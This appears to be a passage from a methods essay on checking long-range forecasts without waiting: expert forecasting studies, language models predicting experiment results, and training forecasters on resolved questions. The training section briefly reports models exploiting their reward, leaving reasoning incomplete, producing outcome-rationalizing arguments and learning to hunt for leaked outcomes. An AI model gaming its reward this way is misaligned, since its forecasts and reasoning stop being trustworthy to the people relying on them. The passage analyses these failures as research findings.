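If people who are good at one-year forecasts are also good at 25-year forecasts, we could use their recent record to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but there is little evidence on whether they are. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a review of past exercises, found that many forecasts were too vague to check and that forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were.

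Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) had better data for *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked specialists and other well-informed people to estimate the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022, they could score all these forecasts.

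| Topic | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Increase in error per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| National borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did better than non-experts, and better than a forecaster who knew in advance how often countries would acquire them. Experts on borders had no advantage over non-experts. Accuracy also declined more slowly for nuclear weapons. This fits the idea that real knowledge lasts, but two topics are too few to establish a general rule.

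The nuclear result is also less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test treated 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and several combinations concerned the same event. The samples were also small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997). Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

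The study also offers a limited test of whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate. A 10% risk in each five-year period implies a risk of $1-0.9^5\approx41\%$ over 25 years. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. Nuclear experts came closest to the formula, which Tetlock and colleagues take as a sign that coherent forecasters are more accurate. But in their regression, expertise made no significant difference to how closely people followed the formula (p = 0.31).

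In a more recent tournament, held in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including some as far off as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have resolved, and that accuracy on them was almost unrelated to participants' views about long-term risk. Giving more weight to the most accurate participants would therefore hardly change the estimated risks. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, but the long-range outcomes aren't known yet. The next questions resolve in 2030, when short- and medium-range accuracy can be compared directly.

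Forecasting skill may not carry over between subjects either. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but the superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance. Experts also thought it unlikely, giving it 8.6%.

### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Some researchers use language models to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments. They compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies that weren't public before the model's training cutoff. Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in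 an earlier version.

However, the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A researcher could still use it to choose the most promising of several messages to test, but not to decide how many people to recruit. If the real effect is half the predicted one, the study needs about four times more participants than the prediction implies. Correlations were also lower in a separate set of 15 megastudies, each testing many treatments at once, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

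Natural science seems to be harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. The models got 14–26% right and human experts about 20%. More importantly, the experts were better at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on the experiments they considered least predictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A laboratory could sensibly skip some experiments whose results its experts find obvious, but if it skipped those a model was confident about, about four in five of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better.

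Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that language models scored 81% on a neuroscience test, against 63% for human experts. Both had to choose between a paper's real abstract and a version with altered results, so guessing would have scored 50%. This format matters a great deal, because a scientist planning an experiment has no real abstract to recognise.

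### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also use outcomes that are already known to improve a model's future forecasts. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a language model makes four forecasts for each event, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the forecasts are 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their logarithmic scores (higher is better) are −1.61, −0.69, −0.36 and −0.11, and the average is −0.69. Training therefore makes the reasoning that led to 70% and 90% more likely, and the reasoning that led to 20% less likely.

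If the true chance was 60%, this pushes the model too high. Over many questions such errors should cancel out, because the scoring rule is proper. But a model may also learn to produce arguments that merely fit what happened, which Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call outcome-rationalizing reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that a model trained only by rewards learned to exploit the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. Its developers first had to train it on examples of complete reasoning.

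*AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its training method rewards honest forecasts, provided no information about the outcome leaks to the model. Leaks do more damage in training than in backtesting, where they only inflate the score. In training, searches that find leaks earn higher rewards, so the model also learns to look for leaks, which is useless on live questions.

Recent results suggest that training can make small models competitive. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for evidence. On 265 questions it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at an impressive 5% or so of the cost. The lead in score is negligible, however. If the difference between the models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, its standard error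 is about 0.009, more than four times the lead. Claude Opus 4.5 was also almost a year old by then. Resolved questions tend to have short horizons, so these results don't show whether the training helps with distant events.

### Comparing the substitutes

| Substitute | Time saved | Assumption needed | Checked against the eventual outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint | Months to years | The early measurement captures the treatment's whole effect | Yes, and it failed in CAST |
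| Surrogate index | Months to years | Several measurements together capture the effect, and old relationships still hold | Yes, for 18-month revenue |
| Consistency checks | The whole wait | Consistent forecasters are also more accurate | Only weak evidence, from 25-year forecasts |
| Reciprocal scoring | The whole wait | The other group's median is close to the truth | Only for outcomes within a month |
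| Short-range record | Years to decades | Skill lasts over time and carries over between subjects | Partly, on two topics over 25 years |
| Predicted experiments | The time the experiment would take | The model is as reliable on new experiments as on past ones | Yes, with good results for surveys and poor ones in natural science |
| Training on resolved questions | The wait for new questions to resolve | No leaks, and future questions resemble past ones | On past questions, with little evidence over long horizons |

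To check whether a substitute ranks AI models correctly, an evaluator needs several models with known outcomes, and adding patients doesn't make up for having few models. With twelve models, the correlation between the early measure and the eventual outcome has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, even if both measurements are exact. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so twelve of them may provide less evidence than that calculation assumes. Running each new model on stored cases, as in the hospital example, would supply all twelve results after one two-year wait.
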